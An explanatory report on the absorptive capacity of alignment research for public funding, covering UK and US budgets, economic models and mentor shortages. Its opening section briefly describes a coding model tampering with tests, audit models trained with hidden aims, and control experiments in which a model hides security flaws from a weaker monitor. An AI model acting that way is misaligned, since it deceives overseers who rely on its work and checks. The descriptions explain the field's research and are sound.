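# How much public money alignment research could use well

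## Alignment research and the public money it receives

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably act as their designers and users intend. It includes work on understanding and testing those systems when done for that purpose. The UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes alignment as steering advanced systems to do what people want, "without unintentional or harmful behaviours".

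Alignment research is needed because developers train language models instead of writing their behavior line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts a model so that its outputs score better on some measure, and the model can learn to score well without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. The two behaviors can look much the same from the outside during training.

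One example of alignment research is the auditing exercise, in which one team deliberately trains a model to pursue a hidden aim, such as pleasing its graders at the user's expense. Other teams, who don't know the aim, get the model, some tools for examining its training data and internal computations, and a few days to work out what is wrong with it. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can tell which tools find problems.

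AI control researchers assume that a model might act against its users. They have a strong model write a large amount of code and instruct it to hide security flaws in some of it. A weaker, trusted model scores how suspicious each piece is, and human reviewers read only the few with the highest scores. The researchers then measure how many flaws got through and how much useful work they lost by checking.

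Debate experiments deal with answers that people can't easily check. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can compare the judge's accuracy with and without the debate.

These projects need engineers, a capable model, and the computing power to train and run it. Other alignment research needs hardly any of that. A mathematician trying to prove what a debate can guarantee mostly needs a salary, so the cost of a year's work varies widely across the field.

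### Who does the work

The AI companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, own the most capable models and study them in-house. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, known for its work on control, and METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. University groups tend to be small, with a professor and some students. The main government institute for this subject is the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, which employs its own researchers and also gives grants to outsiders.

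About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. A similar count for 2022 came to about 400. The 2025 number comes from a list of 70 technical organizations and 45 others. The list's compiler found them with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. Of the technical staff, about 130 were at universities, 90 at four AI companies, 50 in government and 350 at nonprofits and startups.

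This count is approximate. It covers people at organizations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses a professor who spends half her time on alignment but calls herself a language model researcher. It also omits several Chinese institutes and lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where one member counted about 18. The list also includes one nonprofit twice and counts 25 people working on governance at a Cambridge research center, of whom perhaps a quarter work on risks from advanced AI. More people are probably missing than wrongly included. "Technical AI safety" is also broader than alignment, because it includes work on stopping criminals from misusing a model that does exactly what they ask.

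Technical staff on the list grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. Extrapolating that rate gives about 750 people by the autumn of 2026. Even after generous corrections, the field is small enough that a mid-sized government program would have a large effect on it.

### From appropriation to published result

Government money passes through many organizations before it funds any research, and most of them can hold it up. The United States is a good example of the first half of this process because its budget disputes are public. The UK institute's published grant timetable illustrates the second half.

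The US government, for example, funds a center for testing advanced AI models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. The center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this year, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes how such a body gets its budget. NIST drafts a request and sends it to the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it to fit the department's priorities and passes it to the White House budget office. The President sends the result to Congress, where the House and the Senate each write their own version, reconcile the two and pass a law. During 2026, NIST was already working on its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. An official who thought of a new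 alignment program in the summer of 2026 would therefore have waited more than a year for the first dollar, even if nobody had objected.

Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025 without a budget, and agencies that had none shut down for 43 days, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). Negotiators didn't publish a deal until January. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that it included $55 million for AI research at NIST, of which up to $10 million was for the center. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes "no less than" for the $55 million and "up to" for the $10 million, so the first figure is a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole and the second is the most the center can receive from it.

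Even after the President signs a spending bill, the executive branch reviews the agency's spending plan and can delay the money. Congress has grown worried about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend money, as Irene Ngun writes in the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The foundation is an advocacy group that opposes the administration's science cuts, but the Senate's draft bills do contain new reporting rules that respond to the problem. The White House budget office also wants rules that would give political appointees more control over who gets grants. Congress has blocked those rules until at least 11 December 2026, Education Week reported.

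The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. Groups that apply hear within two to four weeks whether they are shortlisted. Those that are spend about two more weeks writing a full proposal with a sponsor from the institute's research staff, and get a decision within four weeks of submitting it. If the timetable holds, the process takes eight to ten weeks, which is quick for public research money.

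Delays are more likely afterwards. The timetable has no deadline for signing the grant agreement, and the project can't start until the agreement is signed. The institute then pays monthly in arrears, and only after receiving reports on milestones. A university can cover a researcher's salary for a month or two, but a new nonprofit with no reserves may be unable to, though the institute will consider a single advance payment in exceptional cases.

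Larger funds take longer to set up. The UK announced its Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in the summer of 2025 and named the first 60 projects to receive awards about half a year later, in February 2026. The researchers then still had to do the work, write it up and take it through peer review.

Finally, a government body can finish a piece of work and not publish it. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* describes a US center that has no permanent director and has stopped releasing its findings. Head Topics is an aggregator, so its second-hand account deserves some caution. The account is consistent with CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays an October 2026 report that the administration plans to move three of the center's senior officials into the White House because of coordination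 problems with the Commerce Department. If the Head Topics account is right, the center's money passed every earlier stage but did not lead to published findings.

### What governments spend

Totals for public spending on "AI safety" tend to combine research grants, institutes' running costs and general AI research, which should be counted separately. A research grant pays an outside group for a project, while an institute's running costs pay its own staff, who may spend most of their time testing models for a ministry. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports an example of general AI research funding. In July 2026, US federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up science with AI, with 278 projects. That money buys AI tools for scientists and was not appropriated for alignment research,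 though some of it may incidentally help alignment researchers.

The table covers the UK and the US. US fiscal year 2026 runs from October 2025 to September 2026.

| Money | Kind | Amount | Period | Relation to alignment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | Research grants | Over £27 million in all, of which £5.6 million from OpenAI and more from other private donors | Announced 2025, first awards February 2026 | Direct | UK government |
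| UK Challenge Fund | Research grants | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Open from March 2025 | Partial: AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and misuse | AI Security Institute |
| US center (now CAISSI) | Institute running costs | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Close: tests of advanced models, mostly for security risks | MeriTalk |
| US center, White House request | Institute running costs | $28.0 million | Fiscal 2027, not enacted by 19 November 2026 | As above | Gates and Szakal |
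| NIST research on AI, including the center | Agency research | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Mostly wider than alignment | Federal Budget IQ |
| US Genesis Mission | General AI research | Over $5 billion | Committed July 2026 | None intended | Stan |

Only the money in the first row is labelled as alignment funding, and not all of it is public. Excluding OpenAI's share leaves about £21 million, but Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several foundations also support the fund, so the public share must be smaller. Some of the public money comes from Australia, whose AI Safety Institute is also a backer.

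The table understates public spending worldwide. It leaves out what the UK institute pays its own staff, about 50 of whom appear in the headcount of technical researchers. It also leaves out Canada and the European Union, whose AI Office has about 50 people on the governance side of the same headcount. General science agencies also add to the total. The US National Science Foundation, with a budget of $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026, funds a lot of university computer science, some of which is alignment research under another name.

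The American figures may soon change. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to Gates and Szakal, whose current figure is slightly above the $10 million in the deal. The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1.847 billion to $854 million. Both chambers proposed smaller cuts. The House version gives NIST about $1.3 billion. The Senate version, released in November, gives it $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary with no separate line for the center.

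None of this was law as of 19 November 2026. A stopgap measure keeps spending at the previous year's level until 11 December, and many Democrats would like to extend it until the new Congress sits, when they will hold majorities in both chambers. A House Science Committee bill would also authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, June 2026). An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later, so the center can't use it to pay salaries.

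The governments of the two countries in the table set aside tens of millions a year for alignment, or something close to it, and billions for AI in general. Private funding has grown faster, especially grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and there are proposals to raise public budgets many times over. But about 600 people did the technical work in 2025, and a government that offered ten times as much money next year would not find ten times as many people ready to use it, so the small budgets alone don't show that more money would be better. How much public money could alignment researchers use well, how soon, and in what form?

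## What absorptive capacity means

Aid economists call the amount of money a recipient can use well its absorptive capacity. In the early 1960s, they disagreed about whether poor countries could use far more capital than donors were offering or had too few good projects to use even that much. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Adler (1965) noted that the term had no settled meaning, although writers used it as if it did. He defined it as the amount a country can invest at an acceptable rate of return while the supply of other inputs, such as skilled workers and managers, stays fixed.

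Business scholars later used the same term for something else. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined it in *Absorptive Capacity* as a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and make money from it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. Students who have learned one programming language learn a second more easily, and firms that do their own research make better use of other people's. A firm that neglects a subject early may never catch up, because it lacks the background to recognize which new knowledge is useful.

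The aid sense applies here because the question is how much money alignment researchers can use. The business sense describes one possible reason that amount might be low. A ministry where nobody understands alignment will struggle to tell a good proposal from a bad one, however large its budget.

Clemens and Radelet (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, made the aid definition more precise while studying a new US program that was to give up to $5 billion a year to perhaps 20 to 25 countries. They say a country reaches its capacity when the return on a little more aid falls to the lowest level the donor will accept. The return falls because aid needs other things that are scarce, such as warehouses, doctors or a senior official's time. Donors can make this worse, as when some countries received over a thousand aid missions a year, each taking up the time of officials who were supposed to be running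 the projects. *Aid Project Proliferation and Absorptive Capacity* models aid as needing both the donor's money and a scarce resource on the recipient's side, and focuses on the paperwork that many separate projects create. An alignment group that has to write separate reports for six small grants has the same problem.

### The definition

Let B be the yearly budget for alignment research and R(B) the value of the research it buys. R′(B) is then the value of the research bought by the last dollar. If the funding bar is b, meaning that the funder wants at least b of value per dollar, absorptive capacity C is

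C(b) = the largest B for which R′(B) ≥ b.

Suppose a budget of B produces research worth R(B) = 40√B, with both in millions of dollars. The last dollar spent then returns R′(B) = 20/√B. A funder that wants $2 of value from its last dollar should stop at $100 million, and one that will accept $1 should go on to $400 million. The curve is invented, since nobody has measured the real one, but it shows why two people can agree on every fact about the field and still name capacities that differ by a factor of four. Adler made the same point about aid, where capacity is higher if the investor will accept a lower return.

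Clemens and Radelet say that setting b is a matter of judgment, and mention the rule of moving aid between countries until the last dollar does equally well in each. Under the same rule, a government would compare its last dollar of alignment research with its last dollar of medical research, or whatever else it would have bought. Officials who think misaligned AI is a serious danger will also value the same research more highly, which raises R and therefore capacity.

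R should only count research that would not have happened without the money. Adler describes railway plans in which analysts credited new trains and workshops with savings that came from closing unprofitable lines. If the railway could have closed the lines without buying anything, the investment did not produce those savings. Similarly, if a ministry pays for a project that a foundation was about to fund, the ministry's money adds only what the foundation does with the money it saved, which may be better or worse than the project. Clemens and Radelet give the example of a $300 million increase in US aid that leads other donors to withdraw $100 million, so the country gains only $200 million.

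The word "largest" causes a complication because R′ can fall below the bar and then climb back above it as the budget grows. Adler's example is a hydroelectric dam, which earns a poor return until somebody builds an aluminum smelter to use the power. Similarly, a testing facility for alignment researchers might be a poor buy by itself but a good one with a team of engineers to run it. In such cases the funder has to check that the whole package returns at least b per dollar. Otherwise the formula could justify building a dam with a very poor return because the smelter's return is slightly above the bar.

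### The average dollar and the last dollar

Most evaluations of a research program report its average effect, which is the wrong number for deciding whether to expand it. For example, one study of foreign aid that Clemens and Radelet review fits a curve in which aid adds 0.314A − 0.008A² percentage points to a country's yearly growth, where A is aid as a percentage of GDP. The effect of one more unit of aid is therefore 0.314 − 0.016A, which reaches zero when aid is 19.6% of GDP. But the average effect per unit at that level is still 0.157, half the effect of the first unit. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that aid was working reasonably well and recommend more, even though more aid would not increase growth.

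Clemens and Radelet call the point where extra aid stops helping the saturation point. Most of the studies they review put it between 15% and 45% of GDP, though they warn that these estimates are only broadly indicative. The saturation point is well above absorptive capacity, because a sensible donor stops before the last dollar achieves nothing. If a donor in the example wanted the last unit of aid to do at least half as much as the first, it would stop at 9.8% of GDP.

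For alignment, this means that all 60 projects in the UK Alignment Project's first round could be excellent without showing that the government should double the fund. The proposals that narrowly missed funding would be better evidence. Capacity is higher than the budget if reviewers turned down 40 projects they would have been happy to support, but not if they had to lower their standards to reach 60.

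### The size of a budget and the speed of its growth

A budget that is too large to spend well next year can be too small for ten years from now. Adler separates the short run, when money can only go to projects that are ready to start, from a medium run of three or four years, when people can work out the details of promising projects and find staff for them. In the long run, the supply of skilled people grows. An alignment funder can at first support only groups that have a finished proposal and people to carry it out, but in the long run the people it funds can include some who are still at school today.

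Development economists have studied whether countries can raise public investment too quickly. Presbitero, in *Too much and too fast*, looked at World Bank projects approved in 80 countries between 1970 and 2007. Projects were less likely to succeed if they took place while the country was rapidly raising public investment, though the effect was fairly small, particularly in poor countries with little capital. Gurara, Kpodar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Capacity to Absorb Public Investment*, looked at road building in developing countries. The cost of a given amount of road began to rise once public investment approached 10% of GDP, or about 7% in countries that invested inefficiently, and the increase was especially strong during investment booms. We can't infer much from either result about how fast alignment research could grow, because a road, unlike much alignment research, can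 be specified before work starts. But the results suggest that the level of investment and the speed at which it rises matter separately.

The number of technical staff in the field has grown by about 21% a year, a rate that doubles it in 3.6 years and increases it tenfold in twelve. The field grew this fast with the money available at the time, so the rate isn't a ceiling, and more funding could probably have raised it. A government that planned a tenfold increase over twelve years would only need the field to keep growing at its past rate, but the field has never grown tenfold in two years.

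### More researchers or higher pay

Extra funding can also raise salaries without producing more research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, starts from the fact that spending on researchers, E, equals their number, N, times their average wage, w. If N can't change, doubling E just doubles w, and the same people do the same research for twice the money. Romer thought US innovation policy had made roughly this mistake for 20 years by subsidizing the demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them.

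The real supply of researchers is rarely completely fixed. Economists describe how far it responds with an elasticity, e: if pay rises by 1%, the number of researchers rises by about e%. In symbols, with k a constant that reflects how many suitable people there are,

N = k × w^e.

The wage bill is then E = N × w = k × w^(1+e). Solving for w and substituting the result into the first equation shows that N is proportional to E^(e/(1+e)). Doubling the wage bill therefore multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(e/(1+e)) and pay by 2^(1/(1+e)).

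| Elasticity e | Researchers, if the wage bill doubles | Pay, if the wage bill doubles | Researchers, if the wage bill grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | +100% | No change |
| 0.5 | +26% | +59% | 2.2 times as many |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | 3.2 times as many |
| 2 | +59% | +26% | 4.6 times as many |

If the total wage bill for technical researchers rose tenfold, their number would grow from about 600 in 2025 to about 1,300 with a labor supply elasticity of 0.5, or about 2,800 with an elasticity of 2.

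The same equations give the cost of one more researcher, which is w × (1 + 1/e). With a salary of $150,000 and an elasticity of 0.5, it comes to $450,000. The newcomer gets $150,000 of this, and the other $300,000 goes on raises for people who were already there. With an elasticity of 2 the cost is $225,000. This is one reason why R′ falls as budgets grow, even if the hundredth researcher is as good as the first. (The model assumes that everyone's pay rises together. A funder that can pay newcomers more without having to match it for everyone else will do better.)

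Romer argues that the supply of scientists responds weakly because students don't know what scientists earn and universities are slow to move teaching places between subjects. He had an assistant begin applications to 60 leading graduate programs in science and engineering. None of them provided information on what their graduates earned, while seven of ten business schools sent it with the application packet. He also cites evidence that earlier increases in federal research spending raised scientists' pay.

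An economist might add that Romer's pessimism shouldn't be applied to alignment unchanged, because he was writing about all the scientists in a country.

A small field can recruit from its neighbors. When a machine learning engineer moves from advertising to alignment, the amount of alignment research grows even though the country has no more engineers. Romer accepts that a targeted grant can move scientists towards the groups that receive it, but says this is worthwhile only if the government chooses better than the market. Moving people is much of the purpose of alignment funding. The elasticity should therefore be higher than for science as a whole, though the difference should be smaller for people who can lead a research group.

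Foreign researchers raise absorptive capacity further. Romer reports that between 1986 and 1995, the annual number of US science and engineering doctorates going to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. A fund that accepts applicants from anywhere, as the UK's Challenge Fund does, can draw on this larger supply.

Two other things soften the result. First, Romer's argument covers spending on people, and he could set equipment aside because it made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending. Some alignment projects spend a far larger share on computing, and a few hundred researchers are unlikely to push up the price of chips. Second, the table describes the wage bill of the whole field. If a government pays a tenth of that bill and doubles its spending, the total rises by only 10%. At an elasticity of 0.5, that means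 about 3% more researchers and 7% higher pay.

### Short of money, short of people, or both

People who fund alignment research often say that the field is "funding-constrained" or "talent-constrained". Under the definition, a field is funding-constrained if its budget is below C(b), so that more money alone would buy work above the bar. It is talent-constrained if a lack of suitable people limits good work, in which case extra money mostly goes to higher pay or weaker projects. Both labels depend on the bar, the current budget and the researchers, so they can change quickly.

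Wentworth (2023), an alignment researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that for the previous few years grantmakers had had more money than promising people and projects to give it to, but that this had reversed within "the past month or two". He was not a grantmaker and said he was mostly passing on what he had heard.

The supply of good researchers can't have changed that much in two months. Several people who replied to Wentworth pointed to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose philanthropic fund had given money freely and drawn new people into the field. Those people stayed after the company went bankrupt and its funding ended. One commenter added that Coefficient Giving had responded by raising its bar. By the formula, a higher bar lowers the field's capacity even if the researchers and their projects stay the same.

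The total that applicants request is a poor measure of capacity, because it includes projects that aren't good enough to fund. An applicant to one fund, Lightspeed Grants, relayed its figures: 600 applicants had asked for about $150 million, and it had $5 million to give. Someone else's rough model put the high-quality requests at only $2 million to $3 million, with a range from $25,000 to $25 million. Depending on where in that range the true figure lay, Lightspeed had far too little money or more than it could use well.

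Choosing between the two labels settles little. For example, someone at FAR, a nonprofit that does alignment research, wrote that it could "definitely use more funding", but that he would still rather hire a person who met its standard than have that person earn money elsewhere and donate it. In the same discussion, Wentworth argued that a large influx of government money would dilute the field with useless work, which would further lower the return on the last dollar.

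By 2026 Coefficient Giving had plenty of money, but organizations it thought well of still had funding gaps. One of its team leaders gave several reasons. Some organizations want more than one funder, and money from other funders is scarcer. Some could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. Some found new uses for money soon after their last grant, and the staff can't reassess every grantee every few months. Others are waiting because there are too few grantmakers to assess them.

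Only the organizations below the bar have reached their capacity, at least in Coefficient Giving's judgment. Giving Coefficient Giving another million dollars wouldn't help the organizations in the queue, but a grant from another funder could pay for good work next month. So calling an organization "funding-constrained" is incomplete without saying which funders' money would help. A government that hears of a funding gap should ask what the organization would do with another million dollars and why its current funders haven't provided it.

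The funding bar also differs between kinds of work. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (late 2024) lists types of organization that the largest funder didn't support, including most of those working on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. Its rough guess is that such groups could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, and that in one recent grant round they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. Coefficient Giving itself has argued that the field needs more funders, partly because its main funding partner isn't well placed to support some areas. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) makes a similar complaint about early-stage and risky projects, but it is largely about political campaigns, which a government research fund wouldn't pay for.

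A field can therefore be short of money and short of people at once. Adler observed that a country might have too few planning engineers to build more highways but still be able to make good use of money for irrigation. Suppose that established alignment groups could use $60 million a year above the bar and new projects could use $40 million, but funders give the established groups $80 million and the new projects $20 million. The total budget equals the total capacity, yet $20 million pays for work below the bar while $20 million of good work goes unfunded. Doubling both budgets would put another $80 million into groups that already have too much. Moving $20 million from the established groups to the new projects would fix both problems without increasing the total budget.

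## Senior researchers, mentors and training

Alignment groups with money to hire often say they lack senior researchers, who can set a research direction and supervise others without close guidance. Many people in the field think this shortage limits its growth more than a lack of money does.

Their argument has four premises. New researchers need supervision, few people can supervise them, each supervisor can take only a few before the supervision gets worse, and new supervisors take years to develop. If all four hold, a government that doubled the budget would get little extra well-supervised research next year, and would have to wait several years for supervisors who could use the rest of the money.

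Few people dispute that newcomers need supervision. A good programmer can run an alignment experiment without noticing that it wasn't worth running, or that a model that seems to confess a hidden aim is only imitating its training data. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, the largest training fellowship in the field, has written that producing a researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out. He thinks it often requires an apprenticeship, because mentors can't write down everything they know. It is harder to establish how scarce supervisors are and how quickly their number can grow.

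### How scarce supervisors are

A fellowship in this field is usually a paid research project of about three months under a mentor. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. He concluded that technical organizations had many talented junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them, even where they had the money to hire. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision. They also preferred candidates whom a trusted colleague had worked with, because a bad hire would take up supervision they couldn't spare. Some larger organizations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on headcount kept them from hiring.

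Teichman reports impressions instead of counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 23 interviewees complained about supervision. MATS also chose the interviewees and ended the report with a request for donations. But MATS trains junior researchers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many are already available.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) comes to the same conclusion after reviewing about three years of posts and documents on hiring. Its author had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on MATS for the technical part, so this is weak confirmation. The review is more useful for its figures on fellowships, some of which come from the author's unpublished research. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many accept fewer people than they have room for. The author expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from fellowships in 2026.

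The 3% acceptance rate makes the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programs. Someone who applied to ten, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one. The empty places are more informative, because a program that rejects 97% of applicants and still has room has decided that the next applicant isn't worth a place. Perhaps that applicant is too weak, or perhaps reviewers with a few minutes per application can't recognize a strong one. The review's author suspects that programs lose many good people this way. In either case, if funders paid for more places of the same kind, those places would also go unfilled.

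Fellowships also seem to produce more graduates than the field can hire. At its past growth rate, the field adds roughly 150 technical people a year, and perhaps 60 more jobs open up when people leave. That makes about 200 openings for at least 2,000 fellows. Some of those fellows work on policy, already have jobs in the field, or will find work at places that the headcount misses. Others are counted more than once because they do several fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers over 600 people from nine programs, 21.5% of whom had done more than one. Even after generous allowances for all of this, there seem to be several trained juniors for every junior job.

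There is also evidence that mentors are not scarce. For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS had about 80 places for fellows, but 87 people applied to be mentors and together wanted 223 fellows. Another 115 people applied to be mentors the following summer.

MATS asked 12 experienced advisors to rate the would-be mentors from 1 to 10. It generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, and some between 5 and 7 who worked on neglected subjects. That left 38 mentors. Some of them then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so MATS went to its waiting list and ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80. The people who were short of time were therefore mostly mentors MATS already rated highly, while many others had time but a lower rating. How many supervisors the field has depends on the standard they must meet, much as the amount of fundable research depends on the funding bar. (Guiding a fellow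 for twelve weeks is also lighter work than managing an employee for years, so the 223 overstates how many people these mentors could have hired.)

### How fast supervisors can multiply

A simple growth model shows what follows if supervisors have to train their own successors. Let S(t) be the number of senior researchers in year t. Suppose that 10% of them leave each year, and that each senior trains 0.3 people a year who will themselves be senior four years later. Then

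S(t+1) = 0.9 S(t) + 0.3 S(t−3).

To find the long-run growth rate, suppose S grows by a factor g every year. Dividing the equation by S(t) gives g = 0.9 + 0.3/g³, so g ≈ 1.116. The number of seniors therefore grows by about 12% a year and doubles in a little over six years. If 0.3 becomes 0.5, growth rises to about 19% a year and the doubling time falls to four years.

Nobody has measured these parameters, but 0.3 could mean that each senior takes on three trainees every two years and that one in five of them later becomes senior. One in five is a guess, though mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS program thought that 16% of their fellows could found a new organization within a year, which roughly indicates how many can work without guidance. To reach 0.5, seniors could either take on five trainees every two years, if they can still supervise them properly, or keep the same number and bring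 one in three up to senior level.

Retaining senior researchers also matters. If 5% left each year instead of 10%, growth would rise from 12% to 15% with no extra training. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* argues that the field neglects retention because it is easier to point to another cohort of thirty people than to someone who is still doing good work after five years.

The table starts from 100 senior researchers, whose number has been growing by 12% a year. In the second row, training improves from 0.3 to 0.5 in year 0. In the third, training stays at 0.3, but 20 established scientists join from other fields every year, starting in year 1.

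| Scenario | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 139 | 173 | 299 |
| Better training (0.5) | 139 | 213 | 512 |
| 20 outside recruits a year | 193 | 261 | 526 |

Better training adds no senior researchers in the first three years, because the people it helps are still juniors, while outside recruitment adds 54. By year 10 the two approaches produce about the same number of seniors, but the field with better training is growing faster. The row for recruits is optimistic because it counts every recruit as a good alignment supervisor from the first day. If only half of them turned out to be good supervisors, the total in year 10 would be 413.

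The field's technical staff has grown by 21% a year, well above the model's 12%. The model's parameters may be too low, or many seniors may have come from outside the field. More worryingly, the number of staff may have grown faster than the number of people able to supervise them. If the number of seniors grew by only 12% a year, the number of staff per senior would double in less than nine years, which would fit what Teichman heard in his interviews.

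### Recruiting scientists from other fields

The quickest way to get more supervisors is to recruit people who already supervise research in neighboring subjects. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) argues that alignment funders mostly wait for applications (a "pull" approach) and should instead "push" by deciding what research they need, finding people who do similar work and offering them money to switch. The model is Vannevar Bush, who got authority and money from President Roosevelt during the Second World War and then recruited a handful of leading academics, who brought in the rest.

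The essay gives an example from cryptography. In 2010, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell published a framework for dealing with parties who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Researchers who study how to verify what AI developers are doing have since adopted it. The essay reports no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered Aumann or Lindell money to do more. A private approach would leave no public trace, so this isn't strong evidence, but funders could easily check such cases. The UK's Alignment Project already pays several cryptographers, although only one of their grants is explicitly for verification.

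A larger attempt is under way in mathematics. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an initial grant of $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. It's too early to know whether the institute will produce useful alignment research. But Tsimerman can get the attention of other mathematicians, and he can run a research group without training from an alignment researcher.

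An established scientist still has to learn what the alignment problem is, and may prefer the part most like their old work. In the discussion of a post about founders, one critic of MATS wrote that it is hard to keep other people working on the problem that matters, because they drift towards easier ones whose solutions won't help. He thought this had happened to MATS itself. Kidd disagrees, but the risk is surely higher for a professor with twenty years of habits and a reputation to keep up. A funder can reduce the risk by pairing recruits with an alignment researcher for the first year, but this takes up alignment researchers' time, which is already scarce.

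Recruitment is also easier for some kinds of alignment research than for others. A cryptographer who studies what a dishonest party can hide in a computation can bring most of the necessary skills. The leader of a group that audits large language models needs recent experience with those models, and AI companies are trying to hire people with that experience.

Paying established researchers to work on alignment is the most promising of the remedies for a government. Public funders already know and fund most of these scientists, and professors can accept a grant without giving up their posts. A program that paid them to spend half their time on alignment for three years, with money for two students each, could add supervisors within a year of its first payment.

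### Getting more out of existing supervisors

Research managers take over part of a supervisor's work. At MATS, they meet most fellows and mentors every week, help with research strategy, track progress and deal with obstacles, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. A good research manager needn't be a great researcher, which widens the pool of candidates, yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find. Some employers think a strong project manager without a research background would struggle in the job, while others think such a person could learn enough in a few weeks.

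The measured benefit is modest. In the summer of 2023, fellows who used an early version of this support at MATS reported that it gained them 22 productive hours on average. The average fellow valued it at $3,705 and the median fellow at $750, so a few people benefited a lot and most only a little. These figures don't show whether managers relax the limit on mentors. MATS would have to find out whether a mentor with a manager can take on more fellows without their work getting worse. If managers let each senior researcher go from three trainees every two years to five, with the same share becoming senior, growth in the model would rise from 12% to 19%. That would be a large return on a manager's salary, but nobody has yet shown that managers have this effect.

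Kidd's preferred remedy is more organizations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that people who start research groups and training programs create jobs for many others, but that the field gives researchers more status and often more pay. In a revised version of the post, he reports that mentor applications to MATS grow 120% a year and fellow applications 80%, while the number of people employed in research grows only 25%. He wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require it to grow 33% to 78% a year. He runs such an organization and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

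New organizations help if they give teams to people who can supervise them. Some researchers at AI companies could lead a group of ten but have no team because their employer has other plans. Others could lead but have never had the chance. An organization that fails may also do the field little harm, since its staff leave with some experience and can look for work elsewhere.

But a new organization needs a senior researcher to run it, and that person will spend much of the first year on hiring, fundraising and accounts. If they were already supervising five people somewhere else, the field loses a supervisor for a year. Another researcher replied to Kidd that AI safety founders should usually have some experience in the field first, because they constantly face hard decisions without a mentor and often without clear feedback. He struggled to think of a successful organization without at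 least one highly experienced founder, though someone else asked whether Apollo Research, a well-regarded group that came out of MATS, had one when it started. Founding an organization seems to be a good use of senior researchers' time if their current jobs waste their ability to supervise, but a poor one if they already have a full group.

### Competing with company salaries

AI companies can pay senior researchers much more than a university or a ministry can. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it supports to ask for larger budgets, partly so they can offer competitive salaries. A government could do the same, but much of the money would go to raises, as Romer warned about science as a whole.

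Suppose a public institute employs ten senior researchers at $200,000 each and has to offer $500,000 to attract an eleventh from a company. If the first ten insist on the same pay, the new hire costs $500,000 plus ten raises of $300,000, or $3.5 million a year. The institute may still think this worthwhile, because the raises could stop some of the ten from leaving. If the recruit was already doing alignment research at the company, the field gains only the difference between what they did there and what they do now. That difference may be large if the new job lets them publish freely and supervise five people, but otherwise it may be close to nothing.

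A public institute can get some of a senior company researcher's time without hiring them. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already mentor fellows at MATS while keeping their company jobs. A university could similarly arrange for company researchers to mentor doctoral students part-time. This would cost much less than matching a company's salary, but it would depend on the company continuing to allow it.

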